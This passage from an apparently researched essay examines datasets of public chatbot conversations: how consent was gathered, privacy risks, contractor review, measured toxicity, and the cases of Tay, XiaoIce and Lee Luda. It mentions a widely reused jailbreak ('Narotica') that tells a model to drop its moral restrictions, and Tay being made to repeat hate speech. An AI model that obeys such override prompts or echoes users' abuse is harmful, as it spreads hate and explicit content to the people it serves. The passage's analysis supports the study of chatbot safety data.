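Xu and colleagues credit this design with good behaviour from most players. Shuster and colleagues show that most players made an effort, since 84 percent of the conversations scored above the minimum for completing one. But they didn't measure abuse or run a version of the game without scores for comparison. The score rewards lines that fit the character, so a player acting as a bandit may score well with an insult. A safety classifier also screened the players' messages. How much the game reduces hostility is unknown, but it probably has some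 effect, because a player who attacks the chatbot for being a chatbot falls out of character and loses stars.

The game also selected for people who enjoy adventure stories. Compared with paid crowdworkers who had played the same kind of characters, the players used "stab" 8.5 times as often and "smiles" 12.9 times as often. They were less interested in peasants and the harvest. Shuster and colleagues point out that a threat to steal someone's money is much less offensive from a thief in a game than from a digital assistant. The same reasoning applies to what players say. A safety classifier trained on these conversations without information about the setting could easily misinterpret the frequent references to stabbing.

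Meta paid only for the advertisements that brought 13,188 players to the game, and each message from a player cost about a fifth as much as one from a crowdworker. The researchers tested how often their models picked the correct next line in a player's conversation from 20 candidates. A model trained on crowdworkers' messages was right 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 83.6 percent for one trained on the same number of players' messages. Training on the model's own lines from the game worked much worse than training on the players' lines.

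Shuster and colleagues then repeated the cycle of collecting conversations and retraining. Over three rounds, accuracy on players' conversations rose from 81.6 to 87.6 percent, while accuracy on crowdworkers' conversations rose only from 87.1 to 87.7 percent. Accuracy therefore improved mostly on conversations from the kind of people who had supplied the data. When the researchers removed every conversation that scored below nine stars, accuracy on players' conversations fell from 87.1 to 85.4 percent, so even the half-hearted players' conversations were useful.

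Unpaid players can also leave, which crowdworkers rarely do in the middle of a task. Shuster and colleagues offered players a small model and a larger one that made fewer mistakes. Crowdworkers gave the two almost identical overall scores, but players who talked to the larger model were about 3 percentage points less likely to start another conversation. This may be because the larger model was duller, since crowdworkers rated it boring or repetitive more than twice as often as the small one. A public log therefore contains fewer conversations with a dull chatbot, and those conversations come from unusually patient people.

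### Free access in exchange for conversations

People will also share their conversations in return for access to a better chatbot. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024, *WILDCHAT*) created the WildChat dataset by paying for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and letting the public use them for free. They ran the service on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept terms covering the collection and use of the data, then click "OK" on a second message that asked specifically about publication. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the service collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices or connections on the internet.

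WildChat's consent was clearer than BlenderBot's pre-ticked box because visitors had to actively give it. But it covered everything they typed. A BlenderBot user who wanted to talk about a divorce could untick the box for that conversation, while a WildChat user had to discuss it elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues expect that many of their users came from the IT community, because those are the people who visit Hugging Face, and that others came from Reddit communities where people posted the link. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration. WildChat contains more toxic messages than comparable datasets. But those datasets also differ in their users, models and purpose, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the toxicity comes from anonymity.

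The researchers had to suspend the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 because of the cost, so conversations from those months come only from people willing to use the weaker model.

### Links that users share

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHARECHAT* that people may behave better than usual when they know researchers are watching. They therefore collected conversations that users had already made public. Chatbots such as ChatGPT let users create a web link to a conversation and send it to others. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for addresses in the format these links use. They found 142,808 conversations from five commercial chatbots, of which 102,740 came from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude.

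ShareChat's users didn't know while typing that a researcher would read their conversations, but they chose afterwards which ones to share. People are more likely to share a funny poem or a clever piece of code than a conversation about their debts. ShareChat's conversations are longer and less toxic than WildChat's. Yan and colleagues present both differences as strengths, but they could simply reflect what people consider fit to publish. The lower toxicity is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people behave better when they are watched, since WildChat's users had clicked through two consent screens.

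Many people who share a link to a chatbot conversation probably expect only their friends to open it, and sharing it doesn't mean they agree to join a research dataset. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, Google's search engine began listing shared ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI then disabled the feature responsible.

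### Removing personal details

Before publishing conversations, researchers try to remove anything that identifies the user. WildChat and ShareChat both used Presidio, a Microsoft program that looks for names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and similar details. For ShareChat, Yan and colleagues then had a language model check the results. WildChat contains conversations in 68 languages, but Zhao and colleagues name ten in which they removed such details.

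Software that removes identifying details is good at finding those with a recognisable form. It has more trouble with a sentence such as "I'm the only vet on the island and I've started drinking again", which contains no name or number but identifies the writer to everyone who lives there. The software can also remove too much. If it deletes the names of people and groups from an abusive message, a safety classifier trained on that message may be unable to identify the target of the abuse.

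WildChat's treatment of IP addresses leaves another gap in users' privacy. Zhao and colleagues published each address in hashed form, as a string of characters that doesn't reveal the address but is always the same for the same address. A reader can therefore collect all the conversations from one address, and the published browser details help separate people who share a connection. If a user names her profession in one conversation, her town in another and her illness in a third, the three details together might identify her even though none does so alone.

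Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could link a user's conversations in this way, but claim that tracing a conversation back to an individual isn't feasible because they published locations no more precise than a state. That claim is too strong if the conversation itself includes where someone lives. Hashing also protects IP addresses less well than most data. The older, still common type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so anyone who knows the hash function can hash them all and look up the matches, unless the publisher added a secret value before hashing.

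### Commercial defaults

Companies with popular chatbots already have logs of users' conversations, so they don't need games or free offers to attract users. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford University, compared the privacy policies of six American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Some kept users' chats indefinitely. All six appeared to train on the chats by default, but this was uncertain because the policies often left out essential information.

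In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with consumer accounts whether it could train on their chats, with the setting on by default. For users who left it on, the company extended how long it keeps their chats from 30 days to five years. Meta has given people in the United States no way to opt out of training on their conversations with its assistant. At OpenAI, the setting that allows training on chats was still on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts in September 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.

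BlenderBot's consent box was also ticked in advance, so consent by default isn't limited to commercial products. But BlenderBot's users were visiting a research project and could see the box throughout the conversation. Someone using ChatGPT to write a letter to their landlord isn't there to take part in research, and has to look in the settings to find out that the conversation may become training data.

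### The people who read the conversations

Strangers may also read the conversations used for training. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and criticise several ChatGPT replies. According to IBTimes Australia, the ratings run from one to seven. Their instructions are to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear, and to stop it presenting itself as human.

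One method combines prompts from the public with judgements from paid workers who follow instructions. The prompts cover what people really ask, and the developer gets far more judgements than users would volunteer. Paid judgements also help against sycophancy, because a user who enjoys flattery has no reason to rate it poorly.

Showing these conversations to contractors puts users' privacy at risk. Contractors don't see usernames, but Cox found that some tasks include a "user memories summary", which describes the person's past uses of ChatGPT and sometimes where they live. The same danger exists with linked conversations in WildChat, since a detail from one chat can identify the writer of another. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share the conversation.

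OpenAI replied that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. In its description of the filter, the company warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references. Contractors are also instructed to report any personal information they come across, which suggests that OpenAI expects some to get through. IBTimes Australia reports that the company did not answer directly when asked whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. After the story appeared, OpenAI pointed to a page on its website where it says that people may review content to "improve model performance".

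Anthropic also confirmed that people review conversations to improve its models. According to The Insider, the company said it does this only for users who have the "Help improve our AI models" setting on, and that it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must inform users. OpenAI could not leave that to the firms that supply its contractors.

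### Conversations missing from the log

An opt-out protects the people who use it, but it also changes what the developer learns. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of all conversations concern a sensitive subject such as health, and that users allow training on a fraction $s$ of these and a fraction $n$ of the rest. The share of sensitive conversations in the training log is then

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)n}.$$

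If 10 percent of conversations are sensitive, and users allow training on half of these but 90 percent of the others, sensitive conversations make up about 6 percent of the log. If the developer then switches the default to off, and users turn it on for 2 percent of sensitive conversations and 10 percent of the others, the share falls to about 2 percent. These rates are invented, but they show that the distortion depends on the ratio of the two permission rates, so a developer can't correct it by collecting more conversations in the same way. Setting the default to off respects users' wishes better but may make the log less representative.

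Bad medical advice or a poor response to someone in distress can do serious harm, but users have good reason to keep conversations about their health or distress private. People who come to insult a chatbot usually reveal little about themselves, so they have less reason to opt out. A log of shared conversations may therefore contain too many insults and too few requests for help. The published statistics on BlenderBot 3 cover only conversations that users agreed to share, so they can't show how large this effect was. A developer could estimate it without keeping private text by counting how often the safety classifier flags messages in shared and unshared conversations and storing only the totals.

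Outside researchers can't see commercial logs at all. Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition that let university teams test chatbots on Alexa's users, was a partial exception. But Shuster and colleagues note that the teams lost access when the competition ended and that the wider research community never received the data. Outsiders can measure how sycophantic ChatGPT is by asking it many questions, but they can't check which conversations OpenAI trained on, whether the contractors' ratings explain the result, or how often the Privacy Filter failed.

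Public datasets only partly substitute for the data that chatbot companies hold. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, while WildChat's first million conversations came from about 205,000 IP addresses and from models that OpenAI has long since replaced. ShareChat covers newer products, but only includes conversations that users were willing to share. Xu and colleagues released BlenderBot 3's conversations partly because academics had no access to data from commercial chatbots. Meta could publish them because it had included publication in the terms before anyone used the chatbot. A company can't easily add such terms for conversations it already holds.

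## What the public's conversations contain

Public datasets draw on far more people than paid ones. HH, which crowdworkers produced for Anthropic to train helpful and harmless assistants, contains 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or nearly 2,400 each, according to *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). That paper's own dataset contains a million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses, or fewer than five each. They came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors can compare two chatbots' answers to the same message, and from the Vicuna demonstration that also supplied ToxicChat. A dataset from so many more people should include more kinds of questions and abuse, but different measures of variety don't always give the same result.

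### Languages, tasks and wording

WildChat has 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages. A turn is a user's message and the chatbot's reply, and 53 percent of WildChat's turns are in English, 13 percent in Chinese and 12 percent in Russian. LMSYS-Chat-1M is 78 percent English. These shares are better evidence of variety than the number of languages, which depends on the counting method. Zhao and colleagues count 65 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zheng and colleagues count 154 in the same conversations.

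A developer can also get data in many languages without using public conversations. Open Assistant, a dataset whose contributors wrote messages specifically for training chatbots, is only 56 percent English. Getting the right range of tasks is harder, because researchers have to guess what people will want. SimpleQA and BrowseComp, two common tests for chatbots that search the web, contain only factual questions that experts wrote. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the public use such chatbots for seven weeks and collected 24,069 conversations from 136 countries. Users asked for a simple fact in only 19.3 percent of the prompts. In the rest, they asked for things like recommendations, analysis or a piece of writing.

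People vary what they ask for more than how they ask for it. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 people who had used the service at least four times. They separated each request from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you", and counted a request or wording as new if it differed enough from everything the same user had written before. The most regular users kept making new requests at a steady rate, about two for every three conversations, but soon stopped using new wording. A user with 20 conversations has made about 14 different requests in three or four different wordings, according to the fitted curves.

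Different users, however, did not settle on the same wording, so a developer who wants a classifier to recognise many ways of asking for the same thing probably gains more from new users than from more conversations with existing ones. Zhu and colleagues looked only at opening messages that asked the chatbot to do something, so insults and arguments later in a conversation may follow a different pattern.

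### Testing how well one dataset covers another

Zhao and colleagues tested how much of one dataset's content another dataset covers. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, on the opening user prompts of different datasets, then measured how well each copy predicted the prompts in the other datasets. Their measure was the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token, which is also the loss used in fine-tuning. A lower NLL means better prediction. If a model trained on dataset A predicts dataset B almost as well as a model trained on B itself, then A covers most of what B contains.

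The copy trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT (an older collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to upload) better than any other copy except those trained on these datasets. It also came close to the best score on Alpaca, whose prompts a language model wrote, and Dolly, whose prompts experts wrote. But each copy trained on 70 percent of its dataset, and WildChat is many times larger than Alpaca or Dolly, so some of the WildChat copy's advantage may come from having more training data. The test used only conversations from April to September 2023 and left out everything users wrote after their opening prompt.

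Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained models on 40,000 English conversations from each dataset so that the datasets were the same size. The models predicted all of a user's messages from a short summary of what the user wanted. The scores below are perplexities ($e^{\text{NLL}}$), which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

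| Trained on | Tested on WildChat | Tested on LMSYS-Chat-1M | Tested on ShareChat | Tested on HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.41 | 6.14 | 8.38 | 5.39 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.61 | 5.43 | 8.31 | 5.19 |
| ShareChat | 6.71 | 6.22 | 7.33 | 5.30 |
| HH (paid workers) | 7.05 | 6.72 | 9.07 | 4.53 |

The model trained on paid workers' conversations was the worst at predicting every public dataset, which supports the case for learning from the public. WildChat's advantage over the other public datasets mostly disappears when the datasets are the same size. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, it beats ShareChat by only 0.08.

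The public datasets don't cover the paid workers' messages well either. Training on HH instead of WildChat raises perplexity on WildChat by 10 percent, but training on WildChat instead of HH raises perplexity on HH by 19 percent. Suh and Chang suggest that crowdworkers' prompts may be formulaic, which would make them easy to predict for a model trained on them. Even so, the paid conversations contain some material that the public ones lack, and a developer who replaced them with public ones would lose it.

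### How much is toxic

Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to compare WildChat with five other datasets, and Yan and colleagues later used it on ShareChat.

| Dataset | Who wrote the user messages | User turns flagged (%) | Chatbot turns flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Experts | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Alpaca | A language model | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| ShareGPT | People who uploaded their conversations | 0.16 | 0.28 |
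| Open Assistant | Contributors to the dataset | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| ShareChat | People who shared links | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a demonstration and comparison site | 3.08 | 4.12 |
| WildChat | People using a free chatbot | 6.05 | 5.18 |

Datasets written to order contain almost no toxicity unless someone asks for it, as Meta did for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Members of the public write toxic messages unprompted, but how many varies widely between datasets. Users chose what to share in both ShareGPT and ShareChat, yet OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a share of user turns 18 times as large in ShareChat as in ShareGPT. Some of that gap may be due to OpenAI's updates to the tool over the years.

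Yan and colleagues claim that ShareChat is also less toxic than LMSYS-Chat-1M, but the comparison depends on whether we count turns or conversations. The share of turns flagged as toxic is 2.9 percent in ShareChat and 3.08 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The second figure comes from Zhao and colleagues' sample of only 1,000 conversations, with about 60 flagged turns, so it is too imprecise to show a difference. The share of conversations with at least one flagged message is higher in ShareChat, at 9.4 percent against 5.4 percent for the full LMSYS-Chat-1M. ShareChat's conversations have more than twice as many turns on average, which gives each one more chances to contain something toxic.

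Most of this toxicity is sexual. Sexual content accounts for 88.5 percent of the flagged user turns in WildChat and appears in 62 percent of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Someone who asks for an erotic story isn't necessarily hostile to the chatbot, so a high rate of flagged messages doesn't mean that many users were abusive.

The messages are also repetitive. Many of WildChat's jailbreaks are exact copies of prompts that circulate online, and the seven most prominent were used nearly 10,000 times in total. The most common, "Narotica", is an instruction to drop moral restrictions and write explicit fiction. Only 211 users sent it, but they sent it 3,903 times. A developer who trains a classifier on these messages gets thousands of examples of the same few jailbreaks.

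Automatic tools often flag different messages as toxic. Zhao and colleagues also ran Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, on WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12 percent of user turns and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05 percent. At least one tool flagged 10.46 percent, but both flagged only 3.73 percent. When the researchers read some of the messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how much both tools missed. OpenAI's tool caught 3.73 of the 8.12 percent that Detoxify flagged, or 46 percent. If it caught the same fraction of all toxic turns, and if every flag was correct, the true share would be

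$$\frac{6.05 \times 8.12}{3.73} \approx 13.2 \text{ percent}.$$

The tools likely tend to miss the same messages, which would make the true share higher, but some of their flags are likely false alarms, which would make it lower. The published rates are therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for estimating how much abuse a chatbot receives.

### Standard and adversarial conversations with BlenderBot 3

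Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations with BlenderBot 3 from August to November 2022. They called a conversation adversarial if the chatbot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, and standard otherwise. Three crowdworkers then judged each message in a sample of about 13,000.

| | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
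| Human messages judged good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Human messages judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot messages judged good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot messages judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |

About a quarter of the conversations were classed as adversarial under a crude rule, which Xu and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. A single flagged message was enough to put a conversation of fewer than 20 messages in this group. A user who asked one awkward question about sex or politics could therefore be grouped with one who spent half an hour insulting the chatbot. Even in the adversarial group, crowdworkers found nothing inappropriate in more than three quarters of the human messages.

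Standard conversations also contain inappropriate messages. If the crowdworkers' rates hold for all 2.46 million human messages, about 248,000 were inappropriate, and about 84,000 of these were in standard conversations. Discarding every adversarial conversation would therefore leave about a third of the inappropriate human messages in the training data.

The chatbot behaved much better than its users in both groups, partly because its safety classifier replaced the replies it flagged as unsafe. But its messages were inappropriate four times as often in adversarial conversations as in the others. Adversarial conversations contain 29 percent of the chatbot's messages and, by the same calculation, about 62 percent of its inappropriate ones. Discarding them would also remove most of the chatbot's recorded failures.

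Yan and colleagues tested whether newer chatbots mirror their users' toxicity. For each conversation in ShareChat, they averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and those of the chatbot's, then measured whether conversations that ranked high on one also ranked high on the other. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.66 across the five chatbots and the detectors used to score toxicity.

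Yan and colleagues conclude that more toxic users elicit more toxic replies. This is plausible, but a correlation can't show it. If a user asks for a violent story and gets one, the request and the reply both score high, although the chatbot isn't copying the user's tone. A user may also become abusive because of a bad reply. Most conversations are harmless, so a rank correlation depends heavily on tiny differences between harmless ones. For ChatGPT, the correlation based on Detoxify's scores falls from 0.66 to 0.30 when it is calculated from the scores themselves instead of their ranks. A better test would compare the chatbot's replies before and after the user's first toxic message in the same conversation.

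### Why no sample represents all users

The main use of chatbots differs across three public datasets. In a sample of WildChat, 62 percent of opening prompts asked for creative writing or similar help, and 7 percent were about coding. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, most questions were about coding and software. In ShareChat's conversations with ChatGPT, requests for information were the largest group, at 34 percent, and writing made up 11 percent. The researchers used different categories, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps, especially since WildChat and most of ShareChat come from the same company's models.

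People's reasons for visiting each site explain some of the differences. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) notes that people came to Chatbot Arena to evaluate models, so conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are shorter and include more odd or poorly defined tasks than those in WildChat. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that these test sessions tend to begin with adversarial and explicit prompts. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that, because WildChat was free and needed no account, its users may have had low incomes, lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or wanted explicit content.

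The model also affects what people write. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has about 30,000 conversations with each of the two models, 23 percent of conversations with Vicuna-33B contained a flagged user message, compared with 3 percent for Llama-2-13B-chat. Vicuna-33B nearly always replied to these messages with text that the moderation tool also flagged, while Llama-2 rarely did. People who wanted explicit content could choose their model and probably stayed with the one that provided it. A developer who makes a chatbot stricter may therefore see fewer toxic messages because those users have left, and could mistake this for people behaving better.

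A small share of users can also produce much of a dataset. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that an enlarged WildChat has nearly 4.7 million conversations from over 2.6 million users. Nearly 95 percent of these users had only one conversation, so the other 5 percent must account for almost half of the total. Some of them may not be people chatting. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found huge spikes in the later data from prompts that reused identical templates for tasks such as translation. To avoid most of these, they used only conversations from before September 2024.

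Companies have much larger logs, but outsiders usually see only summaries of them. Hicke and Tomlinson studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Those conversations cannot be released publicly, so they repeated their analyses on WildChat to let others check them. WildChat's users are more heavily engaged than Copilot's. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares WildChat's Australian users with OpenAI Signals, the company's usage figures, but warns that the two may differ in period, users and method of classification. Even a company's complete log would cover only its own customers. In ShareChat, 63 percent of requests to Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, were for information, nearly twice ChatGPT's share.

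Giving each dataset the same mix of topics doesn't correct these differences well. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from using only the user's messages. It was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing. They then selected conversations from pairs of datasets so that both had the same mix of purposes, topics, follow-ups and lengths. The classifier's accuracy on these pairs fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points and was still at least 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

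These remaining differences can change the result of a safety or quality test. Suh and Chang trained one model on WildChat and another on ShareChat to play the user, and had both bring the same maths problems to the same chatbot. The chatbot solved 10 percent of the problems with the WildChat-trained user and 27 percent with the ShareChat-trained user.

### Variety and rare harms

A dataset can cover many topics and languages but contain very few examples of the most serious situations. Among the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's tool flagged 33,968 for sexual content but only 863 for self-harm. WildChat's overall rate of flagged user turns is 11 times Open Assistant's, but its rate for self-harm is almost the same, at 0.05 percent compared with 0.04 percent.

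Developers who need examples in a particular language will find even fewer. German makes up 1.3 percent of WildChat's 2.64 million turns, or about 34,000. If 0.05 percent of these concern self-harm, the dataset contains about 17 German examples. It probably contains none in many of its 68 languages.

The coverage test wouldn't reveal this gap, because it averages over all prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 comes from someone planning suicide, and better training data would lower a model's NLL on those prompts from 4 to 3. The overall average would fall by only 0.0001. A dataset could therefore score very well on coverage and still leave a chatbot poorly trained for conversations in which a bad reply could lead to someone's death.

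Counts of flagged messages also leave out questions that are dangerous to answer badly but contain no toxic language, such as the earlier one about rice. WildChat may contain many of these.

A developer can search a large log for more examples like the few it already has. Suh and Chang tested a general version of this, using a classifier to select conversations that resembled a target dataset. With HH as the target, training on 20,000 selected conversations gave a perplexity of 5.14, better than the 5.26 from 40,000 random ones. The same method might find more conversations about self-harm, including some that moderation tools missed. It can't find conversations that users kept private or never had with that chatbot, so a developer still has to pay people who know the subject and the language to write examples of those.

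## How users' abuse gets into a chatbot

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that immigrants are parasites. There are four ways in which this remark could affect what the chatbot writes.

A user who sends a chatbot a hateful sentence about a group of people could order it to repeat the sentence. If it does, it has produced hate speech, but it hasn't learned anything and is no more likely to insult the next person. The developer could also put the user's message into the training data as text to imitate, which would make the model more likely to write something similar to other people. Or the chatbot might have replied "They really are". If the developer then trains it to imitate its own past replies, it becomes more likely to agree with other hateful messages. Finally, the user could give that reply a thumbs up, and a developer who trusts the rating will train the model to produce more replies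 like it.

Abuse that users get a chatbot to say through a repeat command needs a different remedy from abuse it learned in training. The developer can stop the first kind by removing the command. A safety classifier may catch some of the second kind, but the developer has to correct the data and train the model again to remove the cause.

### Tay and the repeat command

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched on Twitter and other messaging services on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote like a young American woman. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and expected it to get smarter as more people talked to it. Tay would also record conversations to adapt its speech to particular people.

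A few hours later, someone posted a link to Tay's account on the message board 4chan and encouraged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, these users exploited a function that made Tay repeat whatever they told it to. Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that Tay denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer. Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after the launch. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's article *Tay (chatbot)*. That is about 100 a minute, too many for staff to check before they appeared.

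Microsoft's first statement, on Thursday, called Tay a machine learning project and linked some of its bad replies to its still learning. The same day, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized on Friday, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. In the apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Lee wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Microsoft never described the vulnerability in detail.

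Users certainly exploited the "repeat after me" function. Another report in the AI Incident Database attributes many, but not all, of the inflammatory tweets to it. The report adds that the public doesn't know whether Microsoft built the function in or Tay learned to respond that way.

It is much less certain that Tay learned abuse from some users and later volunteered it to others. The article that describes the 4chan campaign claims that it did, citing Tay's reply to a user who innocently asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay produced this reply without the repeat function, and may have done so without learning from the trolls. It had trained on public data before the launch, and a model trained on text that discusses atheism, totalitarianism and Hitler together can easily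 combine them into nonsense.

The surviving tweets can't show whether Tay learned to be abusive from users or only repeated what they wrote. Microsoft deleted the offensive tweets, and *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) notes that many survived as screenshots. A screenshot may leave out the message that prompted Tay's reply, so a repeated insult can look spontaneous. Microsoft could have tested whether Tay had learned the abuse by putting the same innocent questions to copies of Tay from before and after the attack. Without that comparison, Tay is good evidence that developers should prepare for organised abuse, but weak evidence of how training on such abuse affects a model.

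### XiaoIce's stored conversations

Learning from the public does not always make a chatbot abusive. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014, and it had some 40 million users there by the time Tay failed, but it had not become abusive as Tay did. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* notes that some press coverage called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" of the two.

Microsoft's XiaoIce team, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), reported in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that 70 percent of the chatbot's replies came from its own past conversations. The system stored each message with the reply to it. By May 2018 it had collected more than 30 billion of these pairs from conversations with users, in addition to pairs from social networks and forums. When someone wrote to XiaoIce, the system searched for pairs that began with a similar message,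 retrieved up to 400 possible replies and ranked them. The team also trained a neural network on the stored pairs to write replies on subjects that the archive didn't cover.

In a system like this, a single bad reply could return word for word whenever a user wrote something similar. Zhou and colleagues therefore filtered the pairs before storing them. They removed inappropriate content and personal details, and kept only replies that showed empathy and suited XiaoIce's character. They also based that character on users' behaviour. They examined conversations from millions of people and classed each person as desirable or not, depending on whether their conversations contained things like swearing and bullying. Most of the desirable group were young women, so the team made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl.

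Filtering stored pairs can't make every reply safe. Zhou and colleagues point out that even a simple "Yes" may be offensive in some contexts. There is no reason to remove "Yes" as a stored answer to "Do you like noodles?", but the same word is a terrible answer to someone who asks whether immigrants are parasites. XiaoIce could decline to discuss inappropriate subjects and had handwritten replies to use in place of improper ones.

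XiaoIce shows that a chatbot can reuse its users' conversations for years without a public failure like Tay's, but it doesn't prove that the filters prevented one. The two chatbots had different users, languages and platforms, and Tay faced an organised attack on its first day. The paper also describes XiaoIce as it was in 2018, so some of the safeguards may be newer than Tay. It gives no rate of offensive replies. The team measured success mainly by how long people kept talking, which averaged 23 turns per session, and a chatbot could do well on that measure while sometimes insulting people.

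### Lee Luda and private messages

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, also called Iruda, learned from people who weren't talking to a chatbot. Its developer, ScatterLab, gave it the character of a 20-year-old college student and released it on Facebook Messenger, where it attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month. In early January 2021, people complained that it used vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist language. The country's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, opened an investigation on 12 January and announced its decision on 28 April.

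According to findings described in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, ScatterLab trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people. The messages came from the messaging service KakaoTalk, and ScatterLab obtained them through two other apps, Text At and Science of Love. It did not try to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a database, from which Luda chose its replies to users.

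The apps' terms mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission ruled that users could not have foreseen from this phrase that ScatterLab would use their messages to build a chatbot. It also found that the company had posted 1,431 messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and that these messages revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. The commission found eight violations of the data protection law in total. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the 103.3 million won (about $93,000) consisted of a fine of 55.5 million and a penalty of 47.8 million.

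The violations described by the Future of Privacy Forum all concern personal data. Luda's offensive replies led to the investigation, but the Forum's account includes no finding about what caused them. Luda's design suggests two explanations. Some of the stored messages may have been bigoted, because people write things to a partner or close friend that they wouldn't say to strangers. Others may have been harmless until Luda used them in the wrong context. For example, "I can't stand them either" is a friendly reply to a complaint about mosquitoes but a bigoted reply to a complaint about gay people.

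Each reply that Luda took from the database matched a stored message, so ScatterLab could have checked why a reply was offensive. If the message was already offensive in its original conversation, the data needed better filtering. Otherwise, the fault lay in how Luda chose its replies. This check is much harder with a chatbot that writes new sentences, because no single training example accounts for the result.

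Whichever explanation is right, Luda could become offensive without trolls. It used messages that people had sent privately to people they knew, unaware that a chatbot would learn from them.

### BlenderBot 3's offensive replies at launch

BlenderBot 3 produced offensive replies within days of its release in August 2022. The launch version couldn't have learned them from the public's conversations with it in the demonstration, because Meta only trained on those conversations later, for BlenderBot 3x.

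A chatbot trained on large collections of internet text can learn toxic language from them, so it can be abusive before anyone uses it. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) measured toxicity in publicly available chatbots of this kind and found that they were prone to give toxic replies to toxic messages. They also gave toxic replies to some messages that weren't toxic.

Users can still bring out this behaviour without changing the model. BlenderBot 3 based its replies on the conversation so far and on its memory of earlier ones, so a hostile user could get replies that a polite user would never have seen. This is consistent with the higher rate of inappropriate replies in its adversarial conversations.

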